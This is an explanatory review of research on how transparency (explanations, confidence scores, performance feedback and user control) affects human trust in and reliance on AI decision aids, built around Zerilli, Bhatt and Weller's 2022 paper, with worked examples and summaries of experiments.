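# Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller on how transparency affects trust in AI

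## The paper and its account of appropriate trust

People increasingly make decisions with advice from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A doctor may read a scan alongside a program's diagnosis, and a judge may see a computed risk score before passing sentence. They can err by accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice, and a common proposal for reducing both errors is to make the systems more transparent. Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller (2022) examined that proposal in *How transparency modulates trust in artificial intelligence*, a review article published in *Patterns* on 8 April 2022. They drew on other researchers' studies from management science, robotics, human–computer interaction and human factors (the study of how people operate machines), and tried to fit them into one framework.

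John Zerilli is a philosopher who joined the Sydney bar in 2011 and holds a fellowship in AI, data and the rule of law at the University of Edinburgh, according to the Centre for Technomoral Futures' profile *John Zerilli*. Umang Bhatt is an assistant professor at Cambridge whose group runs laboratory and field experiments on how people work with AI, according to King's College, Cambridge's profile *Umang Bhatt*. Adrian Weller is a machine-learning researcher. A Turing AI Fellowship and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, supported his work on the review.

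Their main claim is that transparency covers more than explaining why a system gave a particular output. In the broad sense, it includes anything that helps a user judge when to depend on the system. They suggest that three other forms may prove more useful than explanations: confidence information (how certain the system is about a particular output), performance metrics (how often it has been right in the past) and dynamic task allocation (giving each case to the person or the machine, whichever is better placed to handle it). They also think that reducing people's aversion to algorithms will probably matter more in the longer term than reducing their excessive regard for them. Finally, they raise doubts about ecological validity, or how far a study's results hold where people really use a system. The claim about explanations concerns only how well explanations keep users alert. Explanations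 have other purposes, and Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues (2023) list justification, control and discovery among them in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, a later experiment on which Bhatt and Weller also worked.

Trust is the attitude that one can depend on a system. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's advice or leaving a task to it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is, both overall and in the case at hand.

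### Complacent supervisors

Zerilli had already studied one half of this problem, people's over-reliance on machines, in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (2019), written with Knott and other colleagues. They started from a familiar effect of automation, that the person who used to do a job ends up watching a machine do it. They used the term "control problem" for the tendency of such a supervisor to become complacent, over-reliant or too diffident once the machine has proved reliable. Building on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article "Ironies of Automation", they distinguished four difficulties. A supervisor often cannot check decisions as fast as the machine makes them. Nobody can keep close watch for much more than half an hour on a display where very little happens. Skills fade without use. And supervisors come to assume that a machine which usually works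 will always work, so they stop looking. Zerilli and his colleagues concentrated on this last difficulty, which is one of attitude.

Complacency is most dangerous when a system is reliable enough that its supervisors stop paying attention but still fails often enough to need supervision. People keep watching a system that fails often, and their inattention does little harm when a system hardly ever fails. Zerilli and colleagues reported in 2019 that complacency affects experts as much as novices and that training does little to prevent it. They concluded that designers can only work around it, by choosing a tool weak enough to keep people alert, waiting for one that outperforms people, or splitting the task so that person and machine each handle the parts they do better. They thought splitting the task was the most promising option, with work passing back and forth where both are competent.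 The 2022 review returns to this idea as dynamic task allocation.

Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller's case study was New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which processed around two million injury claims a year and accepted about 96% of them. Its planned software would approve simple claims and pass the rest to staff, but could not decline any. This meant nobody would have to monitor the mostly correct approvals for rare mistakes.

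The 2019 paper did not explain to designers what over-reliance looks like or how much dependence on an algorithm is healthy. It called this the measurement problem and left it to other researchers.

### From opposition to loafing

In their 2022 review, Zerilli and colleagues place the ideal amount of trust at the midpoint of a spectrum and call it algorithmic vigilance. One end of the spectrum is opposition, which they describe as extreme algorithm aversion or distrust. The other is loafing, which is extreme automation complacency or bias.

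The word "loafing" comes from "social loafing", psychologists' term for putting in less effort when sharing a task with others. The loafing end of the spectrum covers two behaviours that researchers had named long before. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* defines automation bias as accepting a computer's output in place of one's own thinking. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* sets out the usual criteria for automation complacency: a person oversees an automated system, checks it less often than they should, and a failure follows. A pilot who never glances at the instruments is complacent, while one who sees that they contradict the autopilot and believes the autopilot anyway shows automation bias.

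Bhatt and Weller later worked with Inuwa-Dutse and colleagues on experiments that tried to induce loafing in 239 people making criminal-justice decisions. The researchers assumed that repeatedly seeing correct machine decisions would cause it. Participants induced to loaf performed poorly, while those who saw only explanations were better at overriding the machine's mistakes.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite extreme. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) coined the term to describe how forecasters often prefer a human to a more accurate algorithm, even after seeing the algorithm do better. The term has since been used more loosely. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* reports that some researchers speak of aversion only where the algorithm is recognisably the better option, while others use the term wherever people basically disapprove of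 the algorithm. Aversion is an error by definition only in the narrow sense, because the broad sense also covers people who rightly reject a bad algorithm.

The contrasting term, algorithm appreciation, comes from Logg, Minson and Moore, whose six experiments showed that lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Zerilli, Bhatt and Weller treat appreciation, like aversion, as harmful to the joint performance of person and machine. But giving an algorithm's advice extra weight does harm only if the algorithm does not deserve it.

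### A hundred cases

Suppose a person and an AI system judge the same 100 cases, and the person answers first. Both are right in 60 cases, only the AI in 20, only the person in 10, and neither in 10. The AI is therefore right in 80 cases overall and the person in 70. If the person can only keep their own answer or take the AI's, their final score depends only on which they choose in the 30 cases where exactly one of them is right.

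| What the person does in the 30 disagreements | Good advice followed (of 20) | Bad advice rejected (of 10) | Right answers (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI every time | 0 | 10 | 70 |
| Follows the AI every time | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Follows it in a random half of each kind | 10 | 5 | 75 |
| Follows it 15 times, always rightly | 15 | 10 | 85 |
| Follows it 15 times, mostly wrongly | 5 | 0 | 65 |
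| Chooses correctly every time | 20 | 10 | 90 |

If the spectrum measured how often people follow the AI, someone who follows it half the time would be at the ideal point. That person gets 75 answers right, five fewer than someone who always follows it. For anyone who cannot tell good advice from bad, the score rises in a straight line from 70 to 80 as they follow the AI more often, so the best policy is at the loafing end. Zerilli and colleagues had accepted something close to this in 2019, when they wrote that if machines became sufficiently better than trained professionals, it would presumably not matter much whether people went along with them perfunctorily.

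People with the same middling rate can also differ greatly in skill. Three people in the table follow the AI in exactly 15 of the 30 disagreements, but they score 85, 75 and 65, and the one who scores 65 would have done better without the AI.

The person who chooses at random also shows how a single spectrum from under-reliance to over-reliance can hide errors. They accept five pieces of bad advice, which is over-reliance, and reject ten pieces of good advice, which is under-reliance. On the spectrum these opposite tendencies would offset each other, but in the score they add up to 15 wrong answers. Someone who doesn't choose at random can also make both kinds of error, for instance by wrongly deferring to the AI when a case looks technical and wrongly overruling it when a case feels familiar.

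For this reason Schemmer and colleagues measure appropriate reliance on two dimensions, an approach that Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, contrast with the single ratios of other researchers. The measure starts from what the person thought before seeing the advice. If they were wrong and the AI is right, they can switch (correct AI reliance) or stay put (incorrect self-reliance). If they were right and the AI is wrong, they can hold firm, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists as correct self-reliance, or give way. Two fractions follow, and researchers used both in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023):

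- Relative AI reliance = good advice followed ÷ (good advice followed + good advice rejected)
- Relative self-reliance = bad advice rejected ÷ (bad advice rejected + bad advice followed)

For the hundred cases, the number of right answers is 60 + 20 × relative AI reliance + 10 × relative self-reliance. The person who chooses at random scores 0.5 on both measures, and a perfect judge scores 1 on both. The commonly used switch fraction, which measures how often people change their answer to the AI's, cannot distinguish between the three people who followed the AI 15 times. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also says that appropriate reliance requires relying on helpful advice and resisting unhelpful advice at the same time, although past studies have often examined the two separately.

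A researcher can compute the two fractions only if people give a first answer before they see the machine's advice, because someone can agree with the advice without having relied on it.

### Attitude and behaviour

It is fairer to read the spectrum as a scale of attitudes. A vigilant person is then someone who keeps checking, and who may still follow a good system in 95 cases out of 100. But the review's definitions make this reading hard to sustain because they combine attitude and behaviour. The review defines opposition as "aversion or distrust", for example, and a person can show either without the other.

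Confusing trust with reliance has muddled research on transparency. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (XAI stands for explainable AI), Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) compare two experiments meant to measure trust. Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, defined trust as the share of machine predictions that people followed, and found that certain explanations raised it. Cheng and colleagues showed people an algorithm for university admissions, measured trust with a questionnaire, and found that explanations made no difference. These results don't contradict each other, because the first experiment measured reliance and the second measured people's attitudes. Scharowski and colleagues also cite an older study by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Workload, self-confidence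 and the risks of the task also affect reliance.

Four years later, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) made finer distinctions in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*. They separate trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour, and within trustworthiness they distinguish whether a system deserves trust from whether people perceive that it does. Each can diverge from the next. People sometimes report that they trust a system but do not use it, perhaps because the stakes frighten them. Conversely, in one cross-cultural study, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements about equally after advice from either.

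These distinctions matter for choosing a remedy. Two people might both accept everything the AI recommends in the hundred cases, one because she believes it never errs, the other because he has too many files to check its recommendations, though he dislikes it. Judged by their behaviour, both are loafing. Telling them the AI's error rate might change what the believer does, but the overworked sceptic would learn nothing new.

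Opposition has a similar complication. Everett and colleagues argue that trust concerns a system's perceived morality as well as its performance. They give the example of autonomous weapons, which people strongly distrust, largely because they see them as less moral than human soldiers, even where the weapons might be more efficient. On the spectrum, that refusal would count as opposition, an extreme to correct. Yet someone may understand how accurate a weapon is and still reject it, and better calibration would not change their mind.

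The spectrum accurately describes what happens when people become more willing to follow a system without getting better at judging its advice. They generally accept more of both its good and its bad advice, which moves them along the spectrum. This is why reassuring users can help those who distrust the machine but harm those who already rely on it too much. In the hundred cases, moving along the spectrum can take a person from 70 right answers to 80 at most. A figure for the AI's overall accuracy would justify going all the way to 80, since it would show that the machine is more accurate than the person. To get beyond 80, the person needs something that varies from case to case, such as a confidence score, an explanation that exposes a mistake, or their own knowledge of something the machine lacks information about.

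## Laboratory experiments on explanations and confidence information

Zerilli and colleagues argue that explanations can fail in two ways. Too much information can overload people, who then follow a system even when it makes a mistake, while a poor or confusing explanation can turn them against the system. Zerilli and colleagues are more hopeful about confidence information. They see growing evidence that people calibrate their trust better when shown a well-presented estimate of the system's certainty, since users can rely on its advice when the estimate is high and think harder when it is low. But they caution that many people interpret numbers badly, and that AI systems tend to be overconfident where they perform poorly, so a high estimate can lead people to trust a system too much.

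In a 2021 paper with Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and others, Bhatt and Weller had already argued for treating uncertainty as a form of transparency. By then, Zhang and Liao had tested confidence scores and explanations on the same task.

### Confidence scores and bar charts

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to guess whether people in 1994 census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status, along with the share of people with each attribute who earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice rounds they judged 40 cases, first answering on their own and then choosing between their answer and the AI's. A right answer earned them five cents and a wrong one cost them two. Half of them also saw a confidence score, which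 told them how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The researchers checked that these scores matched the model's success rate.

Participants who saw the confidence scores switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to switch slightly less often when it was below 60%. Those who saw no scores switched at about the same rate whatever the AI's confidence. The same pattern appeared among participants who had to decide whether to hand a case over to the AI without seeing its prediction. But showing the scores did not make the final answers more accurate.

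For a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues recruited nine more people and showed them a bar chart instead of a score. The bars showed how far each fact had pushed the prediction towards a high or low income. They compared this group with two groups of nine from the first experiment, one shown scores and one shown only predictions. People with the bar chart switched about as often as those with only predictions, and significantly less often than those with scores. Accuracy again did not differ significantly. Groups of nine are too small to rule out a modest benefit from the charts, so this is weak evidence for a general claim about explanations.

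Bansal and colleagues also found that explanations did not improve performance in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), which compared AI predictions with and without explanations on tasks that included reading comprehension. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) place it among studies with the same result, in which people and the AI were about equally good at the task. Explanations in these studies seemed to make people accept more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, and in Bansal and colleagues' case this happened even with human-written explanations. A synthesis by Schemmer and colleagues, cited in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), likewise found that explanations may not generally improve accuracy beyond the prediction alone.

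Equal skill between people and the AI matters because explanations can look helpful when the AI is far better than its users. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, close to chance, so anything that made participants follow the AI more often would have raised their scores. Zhang and colleagues re-examined those results and found that explanations had made participants more likely to accept the AI's wrong answers as well as its right ones.

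### What the person has to add

People could learn when to trust the AI and still do no better, because a low confidence score only helps someone who has a better answer to use instead.

Suppose an AI marks 50 cases as 90% certain and gets 45 of them right, and marks another 50 as 60% certain and gets 30 right. Ana and Ben each get 70 of the 100 cases right on their own. Ana, like the AI, does worse on the cases marked 60%, while Ben has information the AI lacks and does best on those cases. Both then follow the AI on the cases marked 90% and use their own judgment on the rest.

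| | Right in the 50 cases marked 90% | Right in the 50 cases marked 60% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Ana alone | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| Ben alone | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Ana, using the scores | 45 | 28 | 73 |
| Ben, using the scores | 45 | 40 | 85 |

Ben gains 15 right answers and beats the AI by ten. Ana gains three, and would have done better to follow the AI every time. She adjusted her reliance to the AI's confidence as carefully as Ben did, but her own judgement is weakest in the cases where the AI's confidence is low.

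Zhang and colleagues' participants were like Ana. They were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI, and were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence. The researchers tried to give some participants an advantage by training a second model without marital status, the most informative of the eight facts, and telling them that they could see a fact the model could not. But the second model was almost as accurate as the first on a reserved test set (83% against 84%), so the extra fact could do little to help participants correct it.

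*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz tournament in which people and machines had more distinct strengths. The participants were 23 experienced trivia players and 16 AI agents, which other entrants had built from language models. The question writers tried to exploit the weaknesses of both. For each part of a bonus question, a human team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, a randomly chosen AI teammate's 59.4%, and the teams' final answers 81.7%. Someone who always knew which of the two AI teammates to believe would have reached only 77.6%. The tournament had no comparison group without scores or explanations, so the gain cannot be credited to either, but it shows how much people and AI can achieve together when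 they fail on different questions.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues thought earlier experiments had tested explanations under unfavourable conditions. A person with an AI's answer can do the task alone, check the answer, or accept it, and accepting takes the least effort. An explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task. Reading an AI's argument about a comprehension passage takes roughly as much effort as answering the question, so people have little reason to read it.

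They tested this idea in five studies with 731 participants, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. On harder mazes, people who saw explanations over-relied less than those who saw only predictions. Explanations also reduced over-reliance more when they were easier to understand, and people over-relied less when a right answer paid more. The last result suggests that people sometimes choose to over-rely on AI to save effort, but will put in more effort if accuracy matters enough to them.

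Mazes are a favourable case, because anyone can trace a proposed route and see whether it reaches the exit. Someone who learns from Zhang and colleagues' bar chart that a man's job pushed the prediction towards a high income knows more about the model, but still can't tell whether the man had a high income. Many professional predictions have the same problem. For example, even a clear explanation doesn't let a judge check whether a defendant will reoffend.

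Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) made a larger comparison of explanations and confidence information in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. In the title, "transparency" means showing the reasoning behind advice, which is close to what Zerilli and colleagues call explanation, and it excludes confidence information. Zerilli and colleagues use the word more broadly, so in their terms the experiment compared two forms of transparency.

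The 131 participants, all undergraduates, chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. An automated adviser recommended one and was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, the display showed only how much weight the adviser gave to speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. For the other half, it also showed how the adviser had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had factored in. If the adviser had left out rain, the rain symbol was missing from its chart, so an attentive participant could spot the mistake. About half of the students also saw whether the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They learned in training that these labels meant it was right 90% and 60% of the time, which matched its actual success rates.

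Among students without confidence labels, the fuller display raised the share of good advice they accepted from 85% to 91%. The share of bad advice they rejected rose only from 72% to 73%, although the fuller display gave them the means to catch more of the adviser's mistakes. Together, these rates work out to about 87 right decisions per 100 missions, up from 82. The students also decided faster and reported a lower workload. So explanations improved accuracy by reducing under-reliance, and they made students more inclined to agree with the adviser.

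Confidence labels made no overall difference, although the students clearly used them. When the adviser was highly confident rather than somewhat confident, students accepted more of the good advice (91% against 87%) but rejected less of the bad advice (64% against 74%), and the two effects cancelled out.

Tatasciore and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which confidence information reduced automation bias among pilots dealing with ice in flight. Low-confidence advice in the pilот experiment was right only 25% of the time, so pilots who rejected all of it did well. In the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, a student who rejected everything marked "somewhat confident" would have lost 30 good recommendations in every 50 to avoid 20 bad ones. Confidence labels are most useful when they identify advice that is worse than the person's own judgement,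 and the students' labels did not do this reliably enough to replace checking.

### When the stated confidence is wrong

The confidence information in both experiments was accurate. In real systems it often isn't, in many cases because of how the system computes it. A neural network that sorts cases into categories commonly produces its confidence percentages by rescaling internal scores to lie between 0 and 1, which does not ensure that the percentages match how often the network is right.

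A system is calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it displays 90% confidence, about 70% of the time when it displays 70%, and so on. Suppose a system displays 90% in 100 cases but is right in only 70. Someone who would get 80 right alone should ignore it, but if they trust the displayed figure, they will follow the system and get ten fewer right. For someone who would get 60 right alone, the exaggeration is harmless, because following the system is better at either figure. Overconfidence therefore misleads people whose own chance of being right lies between the real figure and the displayed one. Underconfidence can do as much harm, since if the system displayed 70% but was right 90 times, the person who gets 80 right alone would wrongly keep their own answers.

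Calibration is also not enough to make a confidence score useful. A system that displays 70% on every case and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its score does not help users decide which answers to accept.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the effect of misstated confidence on 126 people who had to say whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but the average confidence it displayed was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

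| Average confidence displayed | How often people adopted the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 |
| 70% (matches its accuracy) | 57% | 11.9 |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 |

Both kinds of error removed much of the AI's benefit. The result for the overconfident AI is surprising at first, because people without assistance recognised only 65% of the photographs and might have gained from following it more. A likely reason is that this average includes both cities they knew at once and cities they could only guess, and an inflated confidence score led some of them to abandon answers they should have kept. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI noticed that its confidence was too high.

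Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with another 126 people, telling them whether their AI was underconfident, calibrated or overconfident and giving them feedback on their answers during practice. The researchers call both kinds of information transparency. About three-quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the fault, but their final answers improved no more than before. Those with the overconfident AI accepted less bad advice but also rejected more good advice. They had also lost trust in the AI's predictions, although these were exactly as accurate as the calibrated AI's. The warning about overconfidence did not give them a corrected confidence score for each case, and many seem to have treated it as a reason to discount the AI altogether.

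*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* notes that earlier studies reached conflicting results on whether showing uncertainty improves decisions, and suggests that this may be partly because many did not discuss calibration. Calibration is a pressing issue for language models because, as Li and colleagues note, some give wrong answers with high confidence.

The quiz tournament also showed that when people consult several systems, the one with the higher confidence figure may not have the better answer, because each system has its own scale. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI teammate answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other gave the right answer, nitrogen, with 87%. Gor and colleagues studied recordings of the matches and found that teams cited confidence in only 2.2% of their decisions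 to revise an answer. Teams were right 52.3% of the time when they relied on confidence, compared with 92.4% when they relied on their own knowledge of the subject.

Explanations did better in the tournament, provided that they pointed to evidence. Those that cited specific clues in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. In one match, a team had the same answer as an AI teammate that was 95% confident. The players correctly switched to the other AI's answer, which came with 80% confidence, because its explanation cited the text of the question. Gor and colleagues did not assign explanations at random, though, so the better-grounded ones may have come from better systems or accompanied easier questions. They also found that players responded to superficial features, such as quotations, while the AI's correctness depended more on whether its explanation showed coherent reasoning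 and an understanding of the question. An explanation could therefore still persuade people to accept a wrong answer, which is the danger that Zerilli and colleagues described.

### Whether confidence information deserves the higher rank

Zerilli and colleagues suggested that confidence information may prove more useful than explanations, but this now looks doubtful as a general ranking. Zhang and colleagues' direct comparison favours confidence information, but it had only nine people in each group and used a kind of explanation that nobody could use to check an answer. Tatasciore and colleagues ran a much larger comparison with well-calibrated confidence labels, and found explanations more useful. However, their students had a single task and up to 25 seconds for each decision, and the researchers think confidence labels might help more when people have several things to do at once.

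The evidence for the ranking is weakest on vigilance, the purpose for which Zerilli and colleagues proposed it. Confidence labels made the students more watchful on doubtful missions but less watchful on the others, where they missed more of the adviser's mistakes. Explanations did not make them better at catching mistakes either. Only the maze studies clearly show explanations reducing over-reliance, and checking took little effort in those studies.

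The choice between an explanation and a confidence score depends on whether the user can check the answer. When the user can inspect a route, a calculation or a cited passage, an explanation that directs them to it is more useful than a confidence score. For a prediction that nobody can verify in time, a confidence score is more useful, provided it is calibrated and the user knows something the system does not.

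## Experiments on errors, performance feedback and user control

People who use a system for long enough will see it make a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied how people respond. In their first experiment, 361 people played the part of a business school's admissions officer and predicted how real students had ranked in their class. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same application data. One group began with 15 practice predictions and saw after each how far off they and the model had been. Another group saw only the model's results, a third saw only their own, and a fourth skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would count for ten more students, and earned a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

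People who had seen the forecasting model perform were less confident in it and chose it less often, even if they had watched it beat a human. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern in four more experiments, the largest with 1,036 people. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* reports that in one of their two kinds of task, the human forecasters made nearly twice as much error as the model. But participants decided only once whether to use the model for all ten students and saw no results along the way, so they had no chance to regain confidence in it.

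### Trust after a mistake

In 2022, Zerilli and colleagues left open how the size, frequency, type and distribution of errors affect the loss and recovery of trust, and which form of transparency best helps to rebuild it.

In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) studied how people's trust in an algorithm and reliance on it changed after it made mistakes. The 208 participants evaluated 14 legal cases, judging each one before and after receiving algorithmic advice that was occasionally wrong. Reported trust fell after both early and late errors but recovered quickly. Reliance fell only after early errors, and it also recovered. Kahr and colleagues suggest that a run of good advice builds trust, which makes people more tolerant of a later mistake.

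In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) varied both the timing and the severity of an error. They asked 364 people to imagine that they were military operators looking for security risks, or social media moderators protecting children. Each person saw a simulated classifier label 14 images. In most groups, it wrongly flagged one harmless image at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. The mistake was either severe or mild. Although the classifier was right 13 times out of 14 in every group that saw a mistake, both timing and severity affected how much people trusted it.

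Earlier studies disagree about whether early or late mistakes damage trust more, perhaps partly because researchers measure trust at different moments. Freel and colleagues measured it once, after the last image. Participants who saw the mistake first therefore saw 13 correct labels before rating their trust, while those who saw it last saw none in between. Freel and colleagues also warn that a designer could exploit this by arranging a system's outputs so that the best come last, which would increase trust in the system without making it more accurate.

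The reason for an error may matter too. In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, Short (2026) asked people to decide whether to close a school because of snow, using automated forecasts that were 70% or 90% reliable. Some forecasts came with the raw data behind them. In the first experiment (208 participants), forecasts were sometimes wrong because weather is hard to predict, and the raw data agreed with them even then. In the second (163 participants), the errors were software miscalculations, so an attentive participant could notice that the forecast did not match the data.

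Short found that people trusted the forecasts highly throughout, and that greater reliability increased trust, reliance and accuracy, but people still relied on highly reliable forecasts less than they should have. Raw data seemed to help most when reliability was lower, but this was only a trend. Each experiment used one type of error, so a comparison between the two types is also only suggestive.

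Short's task shows why the size of an error is a poor guide to its consequences. The school should close for six inches of snow. A forecast of four inches when six fall wrongly keeps the school open. A forecast of three inches when five fall is just as inaccurate, but leads to the right decision.

Users' trust in a system tends to keep falling if it is less than 70% reliable, according to Dalhousie University's *Most people don't trust automation and it gets worse*, while a more reliable system can usually keep some of that trust.

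Researchers know less about how to repair trust. *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (Wadley, 2023) describes a study in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored people's trust in a robot after three mistakes. Participants in Kahr and colleagues' study regained trust just by receiving more good advice, but they had seen only occasional errors. Neither study compared explanations with confidence information or performance metrics, so the second open question remains largely unanswered.

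The best form of transparency may also depend on what the restored trust is for. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* summarises an experiment with a simulated swarm of drones, in which trust built on the swarm's reliability led people to rely on it more, while trust built on transparency led to more correct rejections.

### Keeping score

Zerilli and colleagues suggest giving users both continuous feedback on a system's performance and a cumulative score, so that they know at any moment how much better it is than they are. The continuous feedback matters most when a system changes. Suppose a system was right in 90 of its first 100 cases and then, after a faulty update, in only 12 of the next 20. Its cumulative accuracy is still 85%, but its accuracy over the last 20 cases is 60%. Someone who is right 75% of the time should now stop following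 it, even though its cumulative score is still higher than theirs.

In the first experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people saw their own results beside the model's and still rejected the model, even though it forecast better. This looks like evidence against this proposal, but they saw 15 separate results and had to work out the overall score themselves.

Results from 15 cases can also be misleading. If a machine is right 80% of the time, a person is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the person has about a one-in-three chance of doing at least as well as the machine over 15 cases, and about a 6% chance over 100. A continuous display would therefore need to cover enough cases to be informative, but not so many that it hides a recent change.

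Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, compared feedback with explanations in two experiments with 1,511 people. Participants estimated how likely couples who had met at a speed-dating event were to want a second date, first alone and later with an AI's estimate. Some learned the real outcome after each couple. Some saw which factors mattered to the AI, either in general or for that couple. The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the AI's estimate:

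Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of 0.5. A final answer of 70% would give a weight of 1.5, and 30% would give −0.5.

Outcome feedback increased reliance on the AI more, and more consistently, than explanations did, but neither improved accuracy much. Feedback led some people to overshoot the AI's estimate and others to move away from it. When people followed the AI and then discovered that their first estimate was better, they relied on the AI much less for later couples and often went against its advice.

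Feedback therefore increased reliance in this experiment, whereas in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments it had made people less willing to choose the model. One possible reason is that Ahn and colleagues let their participants give each estimate as much weight as they liked, while Dietvorst and colleagues required theirs to accept or reject all ten predictions together.

Telling people how accurate an AI system is can even make their decisions worse. Kunar, Montana and Watson gave more than 600 people without medical training a short lesson in spotting cancer on mammograms, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions*. Most of them had help from a detection program that marked suspicious areas and was right in 33%, 66% or 83% of trials. Those who knew the program's accuracy were worse at distinguishing scans with cancer from scans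 without it, and more inclined to report cancer, than those who did not. With the two less accurate programs, they raised more false alarms but missed no fewer cancers. The researchers concluded that the information had made people over-rely on the program.

It is strange that people would rely more on a program after learning that it is right only a third of the time. Perhaps any official figure makes a program seem properly tested. A single accuracy figure also leaves out how often the program's marks are right, which someone looking at a marked area needs to know. Suppose a program examines 100 scans, ten of which show cancer, and correctly marks eight of the ten but also marks 26 healthy scans. It is right about 72 scans, but fewer than one in four of the scans it marks show cancer.

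None of these researchers tested the running comparison between person and machine that Zerilli and colleagues had in mind. Such a display could itself encourage loafing if the system is reliable, because it would mostly show successes, and Inuwa-Dutse and colleagues used repeated success to induce loafing.

### A little control

People may object more to being unable to correct an algorithm's mistakes than to the mistakes themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues had found that people think algorithms are better at weighing information consistently, but humans are better at learning from mistakes and spotting exceptions. So in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts.

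Participants predicted high-school students' percentiles on a maths test and knew the model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. They chose between their own forecasts and the model's, with different limits on how far they could adjust the model's forecasts.

| Adjustment allowed | Chose the model, first study (288 people) | Chose the model, third study (816 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
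| Up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | not tested | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | not tested | 68% |

Letting people adjust the algorithm's forecasts by up to two percentiles persuaded almost as many of them to use it as letting them adjust by up to ten. Most people didn't make the full adjustment they were allowed, and those allowed ten percentiles in the first study changed the forecasts by less than five on average. A later replication, *Overcoming algorithm aversion: A comparison between process and outcome control*, only partly confirmed that this kind of control reduces aversion.

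Control also changed how people reacted to errors. In the fourth study, 818 people made ten forecasts and then learned how they had done. Those who had been forced to accept the model's forecasts became less satisfied and less confident, while those who could adjust them did not, although they performed no better. Later, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts chose to use the model without any changes, compared with 12% of the others. Control helps to overcome aversion, but it may also harm calibration, because people who feel in control may pay less attention to evidence that a system is performing badly.

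Adjustments often made the forecasts worse. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that this loss is worth accepting if it persuades people to use the model at all. Suppose people's own forecasts are wrong by 24 percentiles on average and the model's by 18, and that letting people adjust the model's forecasts raises the share who use it from 32% to 76%. The average error across everyone then falls as long as the adjustments add less than about 3.5 percentiles to the model's error. But if 90% of people would have used the model anyway and control persuades the rest to use it, adjustments that add more than 0.6 percentiles raise the average error. Control is therefore most useful where many people would otherwise refuse to use the model.

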